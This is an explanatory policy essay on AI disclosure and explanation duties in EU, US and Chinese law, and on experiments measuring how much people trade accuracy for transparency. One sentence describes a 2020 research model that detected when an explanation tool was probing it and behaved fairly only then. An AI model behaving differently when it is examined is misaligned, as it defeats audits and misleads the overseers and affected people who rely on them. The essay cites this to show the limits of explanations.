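# Whether the Public Undervalues AI Disclosure and Explanation, and What Follows for Policy

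## What AI disclosure and explanation rules require, and what it would mean to undervalue them

AI disclosure means telling people that artificial intelligence is used in something they see or use, or in a decision about them. For example, a company might disclose that its helpline agent is software, or a newspaper that a program generated a picture. An explanation tells a user or an affected person why an AI system produced a particular output. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China have made both legal duties, mostly since 2018. In *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), the European Commission described the purpose of the newest European duties as helping people recognise AI and "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". That purpose depends on people noticing and using the information, but in many experiments they ignore it or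 give it up in exchange for other benefits.

Suppose a bank in Vienna refuses a woman a €10,000 loan because a scoring model rated her too risky. The bank's email links to an explanation of how the model used her data, but she never opens it. She may have missed something valuable, because the page would have shown that the model counted a debt she repaid years ago. Or she may have guessed correctly that a list of factors would not get her the loan, and spent the time applying elsewhere. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we need to know what the law entitled her to and what the page could have done for her.

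### Who gives what to whom

"Disclosure" and "transparency" cover at least six practices, which differ in who supplies the information and who receives it.

| Kind | Who gives it | Who receives it | What it conveys | A duty of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | The company behind a chatbot or voice agent | The person dealing with it | That this is an AI system and not a human | AI Act, Article 50(1) |
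| AI label | Whoever publishes the content | Readers, viewers, listeners | That AI made or altered the content | AI Act, Article 50(4) |
| Use disclosure | A person or organisation that used AI in its work | Clients, applicants, readers | That it did so | New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools |
| Intent disclosure | The company that instructs the system | The person dealing with it | What the company told the system to achieve with them | No general duty in the EU |
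| Explanation | The organisation that took the decision | The person it affects | Why the system produced this output | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h); AI Act, Article 86 |
| Institutional disclosure | Developers and organisations that use AI | Regulators, auditors, courts, researchers | Technical documentation, test results, logs | AI Act, Article 11 |

The Vienna applicant could encounter several of these in one afternoon. The bank's chatbot identifies itself as software, a notice mentions automated scoring, the email links to an explanation, and a supervisor holds documents about the model that she will never see. An identity disclosure takes a second to read and no expertise, an explanation takes minutes and some understanding of credit, and institutional disclosure requires nothing of her. The fact that she ignored the link is therefore weak evidence about how she values the chatbot's disclosure,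 and no evidence about whether the supervisor needs those documents.

### The European duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use those systems in their own activities. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, places duties on both.

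Providers must design chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission says that providers should read this exception narrowly, and that it applies only if an average person who is reasonably well-informed, circumspect and observant would find it obvious. The Commission's guidelines go further for AI agents, which act on someone's behalf, for example by making bookings or selling insurance. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *EU AI Act* (2026) that an agent must disclose both that it is AI and whom it acts for, and that a line in the terms of service or a name such as "assistant" is not enough. This is close to intent disclosure, but a customer who learns that the agent works for the insurer still does not learn that the insurer told it to steer her towards the more expensive policy.

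Deployers have three duties under the same article. They must inform people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them (the latter sorts people by features such as the face). They must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Faegre Drinker adds that a routine or pro-forma review does not qualify. The law firms that summarise the article put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

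Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have a separate duty to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect its origin. Readers do not see these marks, so they are not AI labels, though a platform could use them to produce one. Systems new to the market had to comply from 2 August. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on sale four more months, until 2 December 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis stresses in *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* that the extra time applied only to marking and did not change the deployers' duties.

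These duties have so many exceptions that a missing label is little evidence that something was made without AI. AI summaries and substantial rewrites must be marked, but spell-checked and machine-translated text need not be. Pictures, audio and video generated before August 2026 need neither a mark nor a label. An AI-written product description needs no visible label because it does not inform the public on a matter of public interest.

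On 10 June 2026, the European Commission announced a voluntary code of practice on how companies should carry out the marking and labelling, in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. The Act calls for marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, concluded that no single technique yet meets all four criteria. Providers who sign therefore generally combine digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark. They must also offer tools for detecting the marks, in most cases free of charge. Deployers who sign put a visible label where people first encounter the content. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice* describes three free icons they may use, one for deepfakes, one for content generated entirely by AI,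 and one for content partly altered by AI. The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of signing the code. Cooley, in *EU AI Act*, tells clients that signatories enjoy "a degree of presumption of conformity", but the recitals of the amending regulation state that codes of this kind have limited legal effect and create no such presumption. The guidelines are not binding either, though national authorities will rely on them. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but, in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. Its page for the guidelines, last updated on 5 November, describes the text as adopted and offers it in 23 languages.

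The AI Act's heavier duties take effect later and apply to uses it treats as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including systems for hiring, education, law enforcement, credit scoring and access to essential services. Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation, keep logs and give deployers enough information to interpret the output. Annex III systems were to comply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council moved that date to 2 December 2027. They also moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They said technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

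Besides the delay, the digital-rights network EDRi and eight other groups object in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) to weaker disclosure rules for the public database where providers register systems used in high-risk areas. A provider that decides such a system is not high-risk must still register it, but no longer has to publish its reasons or the countries where it sells the system. Hardly any loan applicants would have looked up that information, but journalists and researchers might have, so such a cut can matter even if the public never notices it.

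### The right to an explanation

The Vienna applicant's claim rests mainly on an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disputed for years whether this gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Some argued that the article required only a general description of the system, and that the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in a recital, which is not legally binding.

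The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified these requirements in two cases, which the textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the court held that an outside agency's credit score is itself the "decision" if the lender relies on it decisively. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee simply sign off on the score's result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the court held that the person must receive a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The company does not have to hand over the algorithm, and a formula that the person cannot use is not enough. The company also cannot refuse outright by claiming trade secrets. It must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much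 the person may see.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right. According to the AI Act Service Desk's page *Article 86*, a person may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III (except critical infrastructure systems) and significantly affect the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because it also covers decisions a human made with the system's help. It applies only to the extent that Union law does not already provide the same right.

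Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026. It is in Chapter IX of the Act, which kept its original date, while the sections that Parliament and Council postponed to December 2027 are in Chapter III. But the right may have little effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Article 13, which requires vendors to make their systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret, is also postponed. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) treats the vendor's information as a possible basis for what the deployer later tells the affected person, and a bank that knows little about a model it bought can explain little to that person.

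Older systems create a further gap. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act binds operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would let a private bank that keeps its 2026 scoring model unchanged avoid Article 86 altogether, though systems intended for public authorities face a final deadline of August 2030. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise concludes that when the right applies in practice depends on the high-risk timetable. For now, the applicant is therefore better off invoking the GDPR.

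### The United States and China

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but it has long had one for credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, told lenders in two circulars that a model's complexity did not excuse vague reasons. It withdrew the circulars in May 2025, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, but the statutory duty stayed in place. Colorado has enacted a broader duty to explain consequential decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

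State and city laws cover other kinds of disclosure piecemeal. A 2018 California law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The state's later AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The legislature set it to take effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. New York State requires shops that use an algorithm to set prices from a customer's personal data to say so beside the price. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to notify candidates, which is a use disclosure, and to commission bias audits, which provide material for outside scrutiny.

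China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content and marks in the file's metadata. Unlike the European rules, they also make platforms partly responsible for checking what users upload.

### Three senses of "undervalue"

People undervalue information when they give it less weight than it merits, so whether the public undervalues it depends on who decides how much weight it merits. There are three possible answers, and each requires different evidence.

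People may undervalue disclosure by their own standards if they say it matters a great deal but give it less weight when they choose. Showing this requires both stated preferences and choices from the same people, or at least the same population, and people must have to give something up to get disclosure, such as a lower price, faster service or a more accurate system. A conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, can estimate how much weight they give disclosure relative to the other features. If there is a gap, either the stated preference or the choice could be mistaken. People give up nothing by endorsing transparency in a survey, so they may overstate how much they value it there and still choose soundly.

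People may also undervalue disclosure by passing up information that would have improved their own decisions. This is the hardest claim to prove because researchers must show two things. The first is that the information helps, which they would ideally test by giving it to some participants at random and measuring whether they then decide better. The second is that people who know what is on offer and are free to choose still skip the information, or pay less for it than the improvement is worth to them. An applicant's failure to open a link to an explanation proves neither. She may not have seen the link, and the explanation may have been useless, or even harmful if a fluent account of a wrong score would have persuaded her to accept it.

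Finally, people may value disclosure at less than it is worth to society. An applicant who reads her explanation and complains may expose a fault that has hurt thousands of others, but she does all the work and gets only her own share of the benefit. Economists expect people to do too little when others share the benefits of their effort. Evidence for this kind of undervaluing has to come from outside the individual's choice. It could be faults that regulators, journalists or researchers found because a disclosure existed, or a producer response, which is a change that a company makes to its product because it must disclose something about it. These benefits count only after subtracting the cost of producing the disclosure.

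An example with invented numbers shows how someone can undervalue an explanation in one of these senses but not another. Let *b* be the expected gain to the applicant from opening and acting on the explanation, *c* the cost of her time, and *s* the expected gain to everyone else. Suppose the loan is worth €1,000 to her and *c* is €15 for an hour of her time. If there is a 5% chance that the explanation reveals an error that gets the refusal reversed, *b* is €50, and she loses out by skipping it. If the chance is half a percent, *b* is €5, and skipping it is sensible. Now suppose that one complaint in a thousand uncovers a fault that costs 2,000 other applicants €100 each. Then *s* is €200, so even when *b* is only €5, society as a whole would gain if she opened the explanation and acted on it, although she would not.

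The rival hypothesis is that *b* is smaller than *c* for most people, and that they give disclosure little weight because it is of little use to them. The limits of explanation tools lend this some support. SHAP, a common one, assigns each input a share of the credit for the result. This suits an auditor better than an applicant, since a large share does not show that changing the input would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation is more useful to the applicant. It might tell her that she would have got the loan with €3,000 less card debt, but that helps only if she can reduce the debt. Explanations can also mislead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a model that Slack and colleagues built in 2020, which could detect when an explanation tool was probing it and behaved fairly only then. The same book cites Edwards and Veale (2017) for the point that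 an accurate explanation is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest, correct or object. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes a similar complaint about credit scoring, calling the methods that generate explanations inadequate and asking for "justifiable AI" instead.

Researchers can distinguish the rival hypothesis from a private mistake by testing how people respond to better information. They can hold the effort of reading constant and vary the usefulness, offering some refused applicants a list of factors and others an explanation that identifies an error they can correct or a change they can make. If uptake rises steeply with usefulness, people were sensibly discounting poor information. If people still skip explanations that demonstrably help, they undervalue them to their own detriment. Neither result would settle the value to society, *s*,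 because the rival hypothesis concerns only *b* and *c*, so the public could be right to ignore a disclosure that a regulator is right to demand.

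## Surveys and trade-off experiments on how much people care

Most people say it matters that someone can explain what an AI system does. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 2,475 people in the United States and Britain about this in seven studies. They studied interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs, but the questionnaires used the words "explainable" and "understandable". Two of the studies used samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons that matched the national populations by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants rated how important interpretability was in a range of uses, on a scale from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important"). The average was 3.70 among the Americans and 3.68 among the Britons.

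Ratings vary widely between uses, which these averages don't show. Among 170 Americans in an earlier study, the median rating was 5 for AI that reviews parole cases, 3 for AI that reports political news and 2 for AI that organises photographs. Ratings did not differ detectably between AI that made the decision and AI that only recommended one to a human. On this point the public's view is closer to Article 86 of the AI Act than to Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only fully automated decisions.

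Ratings were higher where more was at stake and where the AI distributed something scarce. To test whether these features caused the difference, the researchers wrote four versions of each of five scenarios and showed them to 84 people. In one scenario, an AI allocates flu vaccine, and the versions differ in whether the flu is mild or deadly and whether the vaccine is plentiful or scarce. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49.

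Professionals give similar answers. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI. Interviews on AI in heart care, reported in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (2025), showed more disagreement. Many participants considered openness about AI essential to patients' trust. One patient, however, expected to hear the result of a scan but was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved".

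### Why answers that cost nothing overstate demand

A person who rates interpretability "extremely important" can give the same rating to accuracy, speed and low cost, so researchers can't tell from the ratings which she would give up first. She may also rate it highly because she feels a responsible citizen should want transparency. The wording of the question can raise ratings further. Nussberger and colleagues told participants to take accuracy for granted by asking how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The survey of physicians also did not present the explainable system as less accurate.

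The simplest remedy is to make people choose between accuracy and explainability. Nussberger and colleagues gave 112 Americans a slider with a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI at one end and a "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate" one at the other. They then repeated the exercise with 1,344 people who matched the American population. The scenarios were the same five as before: vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights. Zero meant indifference, and the average answer was 0.36 towards accuracy in the smaller study and 0.32 in the larger one. People leaned further towards accuracy when stakes were high and resources scarce, the conditions under which other participants had rated interpretability most important.

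These preferences are consistent. Someone facing a dangerous operation can care more than usual about both the surgeon's explanations and her skill, and still put skill first. The result therefore shows that a high rating for interpretability does not indicate how much someone would give up for it. It does not show that people undervalue interpretability by their own standards.

The preference for accuracy was also modest. The spread of the answers implies that the slider ran at least 1.4 points each way from its midpoint, so the average answer was at most a quarter of the way from indifference to the accurate end. That is surprisingly low, since an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well anyone can explain it. Either many participants would have accepted a lot of error in return for understanding, or they did not take the labels at the ends literally. The researchers note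 that their definition of accuracy, which referred to making fewer "mistakes", may have biased answers towards accuracy by making it sound more attractive.

The finding about stakes is weaker than it sounds. In the smaller study, each participant saw all four versions of a scenario and could compare them. In the larger one, each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, and the effects shrank to 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations. When the researchers stopped mentioning that stakes and scarcity could vary, the effect of scarcity was no longer statistically significant.

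Nussberger and colleagues still see a danger in what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "intellectual debt": relying on answers without understanding why they are right. A drug that works for unknown reasons can harm patients who take it with another drug, and AI systems that interact may go wrong in similar ways. The researchers worry that people rely most on unexplained answers where an unexpected failure would do the most damage. Their argument concerns the value of interpretability to society, the *s* in the earlier loan example, and participants who were thinking about a single vaccine or job had little reason to consider it.

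### How much detection people would give up

Unlike a slider that runs from perfect to useless, a conjoint experiment can show how many percentage points of accuracy an explanation is worth to respondents, because every option has a stated level of each feature. The choices are still hypothetical, unlike in experiments where people spend real money, but respondents have to give up some of one feature to get more of another.

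König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, ran two such experiments with more than 3,000 people from representative German samples. Each respondent made ten choices between two algorithms, with the option of having no algorithm at all. In the first experiment the algorithms predicted burglaries, and in the second they predicted either burglaries or skin cancer. They differed in four respects:

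- The detection rate was the share of actual burglaries or cancers that the algorithm predicted: 5%, 10% or 15%. Some respondents in the second experiment saw 85%, 90% or 95% instead.
- Under transparency, either only the software company knew how the algorithm worked, or the organisation using it understood its general logic, or independent experts had tested it thoroughly.
- Stakeholders had no say in the design, gave their opinions, or gave their consent.
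- The running cost was €6, €12 or €18 per household per year.

The statistical model assigns each algorithm a utility, a number that is higher the more attractive respondents find it. In the first experiment each extra percentage point of detection added about 0.15. If the police understood the algorithm's logic, that added as much as 4.5 points of detection, or about 0.68 (4.5 × 0.15). For a choice between two algorithms A and B, the model gives the probability of choosing A as

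P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)),

where U_A and U_B are their utilities. Take an algorithm that only its maker understands and that predicts 10% of burglaries, and compare it with one that the police understand and that predicts 5%. The extra five points of detection are worth 0.75 and the police's insight is worth 0.68. The opaque algorithm wins, but only by about 52 to 48. If both predict the same share of burglaries, the one that the police understand wins by about 66 to 34.

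König and colleagues conclude that citizens will trade away transparency for "small effectiveness gains". Five points is small on a scale of 100, but an algorithm that improves from 5% to 10% catches twice as many burglaries. Respondents therefore place substantial value on transparency, since an opaque system has to be twice as effective for them to rate it equal to a transparent one.

The results at high detection rates make the phrase even harder to defend. Respondents treated transparency there as worth more than six percentage points of detection, so they would have preferred an inspected system that finds 85% of skin cancers to an opaque one that finds 90%. Of every 100 people who develop the disease, the inspected system misses 15 and the opaque one 10. For respondents to prefer the opaque system, it would have to find more than 91%, which means missing at least 40% fewer cancers than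 the inspected one.

Neither figure is a fixed measure of how much people value transparency, though. Respondents who saw skin cancer algorithms that missed at least 85 cases in 100 were no more inclined to reject them than respondents who saw algorithms that missed at most 15. As König and colleagues also suggest, respondents seem to have compared the options with each other without any standard for what a good algorithm should achieve, so a different set of options might have produced different figures.

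The detection rate also leaves out false alarms. An algorithm can predict more burglaries just by flagging more streets, which burdens the residents and the police who patrol there. König and colleagues used a single measure to keep the task simple. Respondents who wanted a higher detection rate had no way of knowing what burdens might come with it, information that an independent test could have provided.

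Yet respondents valued thorough testing by independent experts no more than the operator's own general insight into its system. This is the strongest sign in these experiments that people may undervalue a disclosure. The instructions explained that without transparency a bias could go unnoticed, for example if the algorithm worked less well in some districts than in others. Specialists who test the software are much more likely to find such a fault than a police department with a rough idea of how it works. Some respondents may instead have doubted that the experts were independent of the police, because the description gave "experts who work for the government" as an example. The result applies only to institutional disclosure. None of the three levels offered an explanation to the person whose street the police patrol or whose skin the algorithm assesses, so the experiment did not measure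 how much people want one.

König and colleagues argue that firm rules on transparency are all the more important because citizens are unlikely to demand accountable algorithms.

### Where an explanation would be of use

Respondents to an online survey spend a few seconds on each choice. The two British citizens' juries that van der Veer and colleagues studied in February 2019 had five days. Each jury, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, had 18 members who broadly resembled the population of England. They heard expert witnesses, questioned them and deliberated on four uses of AI. In each case they voted for one of three systems:

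| Use | Below human accuracy, full explanation | Human accuracy, partial explanation | Above human accuracy, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons are more informative than the totals. They noted that stroke patients need fast, correct treatment and seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. One group said of a kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". By contrast, jurors thought a rejected job candidate could use feedback to do better next time, and an offender could learn what to work on. They also thought that data on hiring and crime were more likely to contain human prejudice, which an explanation might help someone find and challenge.

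This fits the rival hypothesis well. The jurors wanted explanations where someone could use them, and gave them up where they thought the patient could not. Their distinction roughly matches Article 86, which covers uses such as hiring and law enforcement but generally leaves out AI in medical devices. Van der Veer and colleagues argue that entitling everyone to an explanation in all circumstances may conflict with what citizens prefer.

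However, thirty-six people is a small sample, and the two juries disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the middle system, while in Manchester the votes split equally among the three systems. The choice of witnesses may have influenced the results. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke survivors, but in the recruitment and criminal justice cases they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, and not from a rejected candidate or a defendant.

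A larger experiment found the same tendency, but much weaker. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, Cornelius König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people, most of them British, to choose one of three systems on behalf of an organisation. The first was 75% accurate and fully transparent, the second 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third 95% accurate and opaque. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.9 times as high for an eye disease as for hiring or credit scoring, and 1.7 times as high as for criminal justice. But the use and the other conditions the researchers varied together explained only about 4% of the differences between participants.

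Overall, the mean and spread of the answers imply that about a third of participants chose each system. Random clicking would give the same split, but it would not explain why those more inclined to trust AI systems chose accuracy more often, or why those who like to engage closely with technology chose transparency. So a sizeable minority was willing, at least hypothetically, to accept 25 errors in 100 cases instead of 5 to understand the system. However, they were choosing for an organisation, and the errors would have affected other people.

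### Why the experiments rank transparency so differently

In Denmark, people gave explanation more weight than performance, the reverse of the German result. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 adults to choose twelve times among three AI systems for use in hospitals, or none of them. Explanation accounted for 27.3% of the total weight behind their choices, and performance for 6.6%.

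The range of performance each study offered explains much of this. In a conjoint experiment, a feature's weight reflects the difference between its best and worst levels. The worst Danish system was as good as a physician and the best was "significantly better", while explanation ranged from none at all to as much as a physician could give. Ploug and colleagues left out systems worse than a physician because they thought hospitals would not adopt them, and they acknowledge that including some would probably have made performance matter more. In the German study, the best algorithm detected up to three times as much as the worst, and performance was given as an exact percentage instead of a phrase. Together, the studies suggest that people insist on competence first and give an explanation more weight once competence is assured. They do not show that Danes and Germans want different things.

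Danish respondents gave the most weight, 46.8%, to having a physician responsible for the final decision. They gave another 14.8% to whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination, more than twice the weight they gave to performance. Danes thus seem to have cared about outside scrutiny in a way the Germans did not, perhaps because "tested for biased decisions" names the harm the test is meant to prevent.

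British respondents also valued a right to appeal more than details of how an algorithm worked. For *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019 about systems that process work visas or parking permits. Withholding details of how the algorithm worked made people 3 to 5 percentage points less likely to choose a system, and removing the right to appeal made them 9 to 12 points less likely. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% made them 4 to 8 points more likely to choose it, and raising it from 80% to 99% made them 11 to 18 points more likely.

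By these figures, respondents valued the right to appeal more than a ten-point gain in accuracy, and two to four times as much as access to details of the algorithm. The rival hypothesis predicts this, because an appeal can reverse a refusal, whereas a description of the algorithm, available on request, helps an applicant only if she can use it. But the experiment treated the two as separate goods, although in practice they depend on each other. The Vienna loan applicant could appeal more effectively if she knew that the model had counted a debt she had already repaid. Respondents who wanted appeals but cared little about information may have overlooked this connection.

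*AI assistants offer challenging choice* (Asia Research News, 2024) reports that when 833 adults in Japan chose between AI assistants that differed in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy use, transparency affected their choices most. Tomohiro Ioku of Osaka University, who led the research, nonetheless called transparency a "secondary" concern beside cost. The result may not apply to decisions by hospitals or the police, because user satisfaction is a less concrete measure of performance than missed cancers, and a consumer who dislikes an assistant can stop using it.

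The newest of these experiments, a preregistered study described by Wighton (2026) in *Medical AI*, did not test explanations. In it, 3,000 American adults chose between imaginary medical visits where AI helped to diagnose a rash. Better performance raised trust and the chance of choosing a visit the most. A clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit, as MacKenzie (2026) reports in *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration, certification by other health bodies and representative training data also helped. The researchers caution in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they tested only one condition, of moderate risk, and that answers in an online survey may not match behaviour.

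Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they showed patients draft information labels for an AI medical device. Patients trusted the device more and were more willing to use it when the label covered regulatory approval, oversight by a health professional, performance, and benefit over usual care. Information about data privacy and safety management made less difference.

Respondents in the Danish, British and American studies were swayed in large part by the assurance that somebody competent had checked the system or would answer for it. A patient can rely on a physician's responsibility or a regulator's approval without understanding the model. People who prefer such assurances to an explanation are not necessarily undervaluing anything, as long as the person who answers for the system has the information needed to judge it. The German respondents are the exception, because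 they were offered independent testing and placed no additional value on it.

### Whether accuracy and explainability conflict

Nearly all these experiments make people give up accuracy to get transparency, and critics object that in practice they often would not have to. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged developers to stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions, arguing that simple ones usually perform about as well. König and colleagues imposed the trade-off to measure preferences and do not claim that citizens will always face it. Van der Veer and colleagues concede that they assumed the trade-off, and they chose their accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, regardless of what real systems could achieve.

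In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested the objection on two public datasets. They trained models to predict which of about 1,000 Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, and which of some 21,600 houses near Seattle had sold for at least $645,000. They used both models that specialists consider interpretable, such as short decision trees and linear formulas, and opaque ones, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many trees.

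The best opaque model and the best interpretable one were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy on both tasks. A gap appeared in the housing task when the researchers imposed a limit that a real agency might face. If tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of all houses, they need the houses at the top of the model's list to be the ones they want. The best opaque model was right about 85% of those houses, and the best interpretable one about 78%. In the task about pupils, the two still tied. Whether accuracy and explainability conflict therefore depends on the task and on the measure of success.

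Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the interpretable models better. They recruited 168 participants who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate, showed each of them one model, either interpretable or not, and asked them to predict its output and name its most important input. Participants' performance showed no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of model, and they rated the interpretable models as more confusing. People who saw a decision tree often picked the factor at the top of the diagram, whether or not it mattered most. The question about the most important input was flawed, because some participants thought it referred to a single pupil or house rather than to the model as a whole. Even so, the results weaken the case on both sides of the dispute, since an agency may be able to use a simple model with little or no loss of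 accuracy, but its staff will not necessarily understand it any better.

Bell and colleagues used tabular data in both tasks, and credit scores are usually built from tabular data too, so the objection has some force for the bank in Vienna. If a simple scoring model would predict defaults as well as an opaque one, the bank cannot defend the opaque model by citing surveys in which people prefer accuracy, because its customers would lose no accuracy with the simple model. The trade-off that the jurors faced is more plausible when the task is reading a brain scan for signs of a stroke.

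## Experiments that let people choose or pay for an explanation

Respondents in most surveys and conjoint experiments never receive the explanation they are asked to value. Other researchers have let participants open, skip or buy a real explanation before making a decision with money at stake. Participants often turn it down. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the explanation was worth to them, which researchers can calculate using decision theory.

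### What an explanation is worth to a decision maker

Information helps someone decide only if it could change what she does. If she would act the same way whatever she learned, the information is worth nothing to her as a guide to action, even if it is true and interesting. In symbols, the value of an explanation is

V = E_x[max_a E(u | a, x)] − max_a E(u | a),

where *a* is the action, *x* is the content of the explanation and *u* is the payoff. The first term is the average payoff of someone who reads the explanation and then picks the best action. The second is the payoff of someone who picks the best action without reading it.

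In an invented example, a lender earns 1 if a borrower repays and loses 4 if she defaults. With a default risk of *p*, a loan earns 1 − 5*p* on average, so lending is profitable only if *p* is below 20%. An AI labels an applicant "high risk", either because of a gap in her employment or because of her debts. The two causes are equally likely, and each normally means a 40% chance of default. The lender refuses because lending would lose 1 on average. An explanation that identified the cause would be worth 0 to the lender, because the risk is 40% either way and the lender would still refuse.

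Now the lender learns that the applicant spent the gap in a training course. If the gap caused the label, her real risk is 10% and a loan would earn 0.5. If her debts caused the label, her risk is still 40%. Without the explanation, the lender faces an average risk of 25%, which is still too high, and refuses the loan. With the explanation, the lender can approve the loan in the half of cases where the gap caused the label, for an average gain of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

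| What the lender knows | Best decision | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| The label | Refuse | 0 |
| The label and its cause | Refuse in both cases | 0 |
| The label and the training course | Refuse | 0 |
| The label, its cause and the training course | Lend if the gap caused the label | 0.25 |

Economists call two things complements when each is worth more with the other. Here the explanation and the news about the course are each worth nothing alone but worth 0.25 together.

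The calculation counts only the value of better decisions. The position paper *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies a broader scheme by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein to AI. In this scheme, people also consider how information will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding. A lender who cares only about profit can never lose by receiving free information, because she can ignore it, but someone who expects to feel guilty afterwards can end up worse off and may prefer not to know.

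### Loan officers who preferred not to know

Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested whether people avoid explanations for this reason. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan 2026), online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender issuing real $10,000 loans. Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one whom an AI had rated low risk and one it had rated high risk. Participants could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or treat the two alike. If a random draw picked a participant's response, that response alone determined what the lender did. The plan registered before the study began, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan 2025), called for 2,500 participants.

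Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. For the others, a $1.00 bonus depended on loan repayment, which aligned their incentives with the lender's. Before deciding, participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's risk score, and some could also choose whether to see the score itself. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes the December 2025 version of the paper, about 80% chose to see the score and about 45% chose to see the explanation.

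Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the scores and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the 2026 version, reports an increase of 8.8 percentage points in avoidance of the explanation. Participants avoided it most often when Chan presented it as a check on whether the AI had used race and gender.

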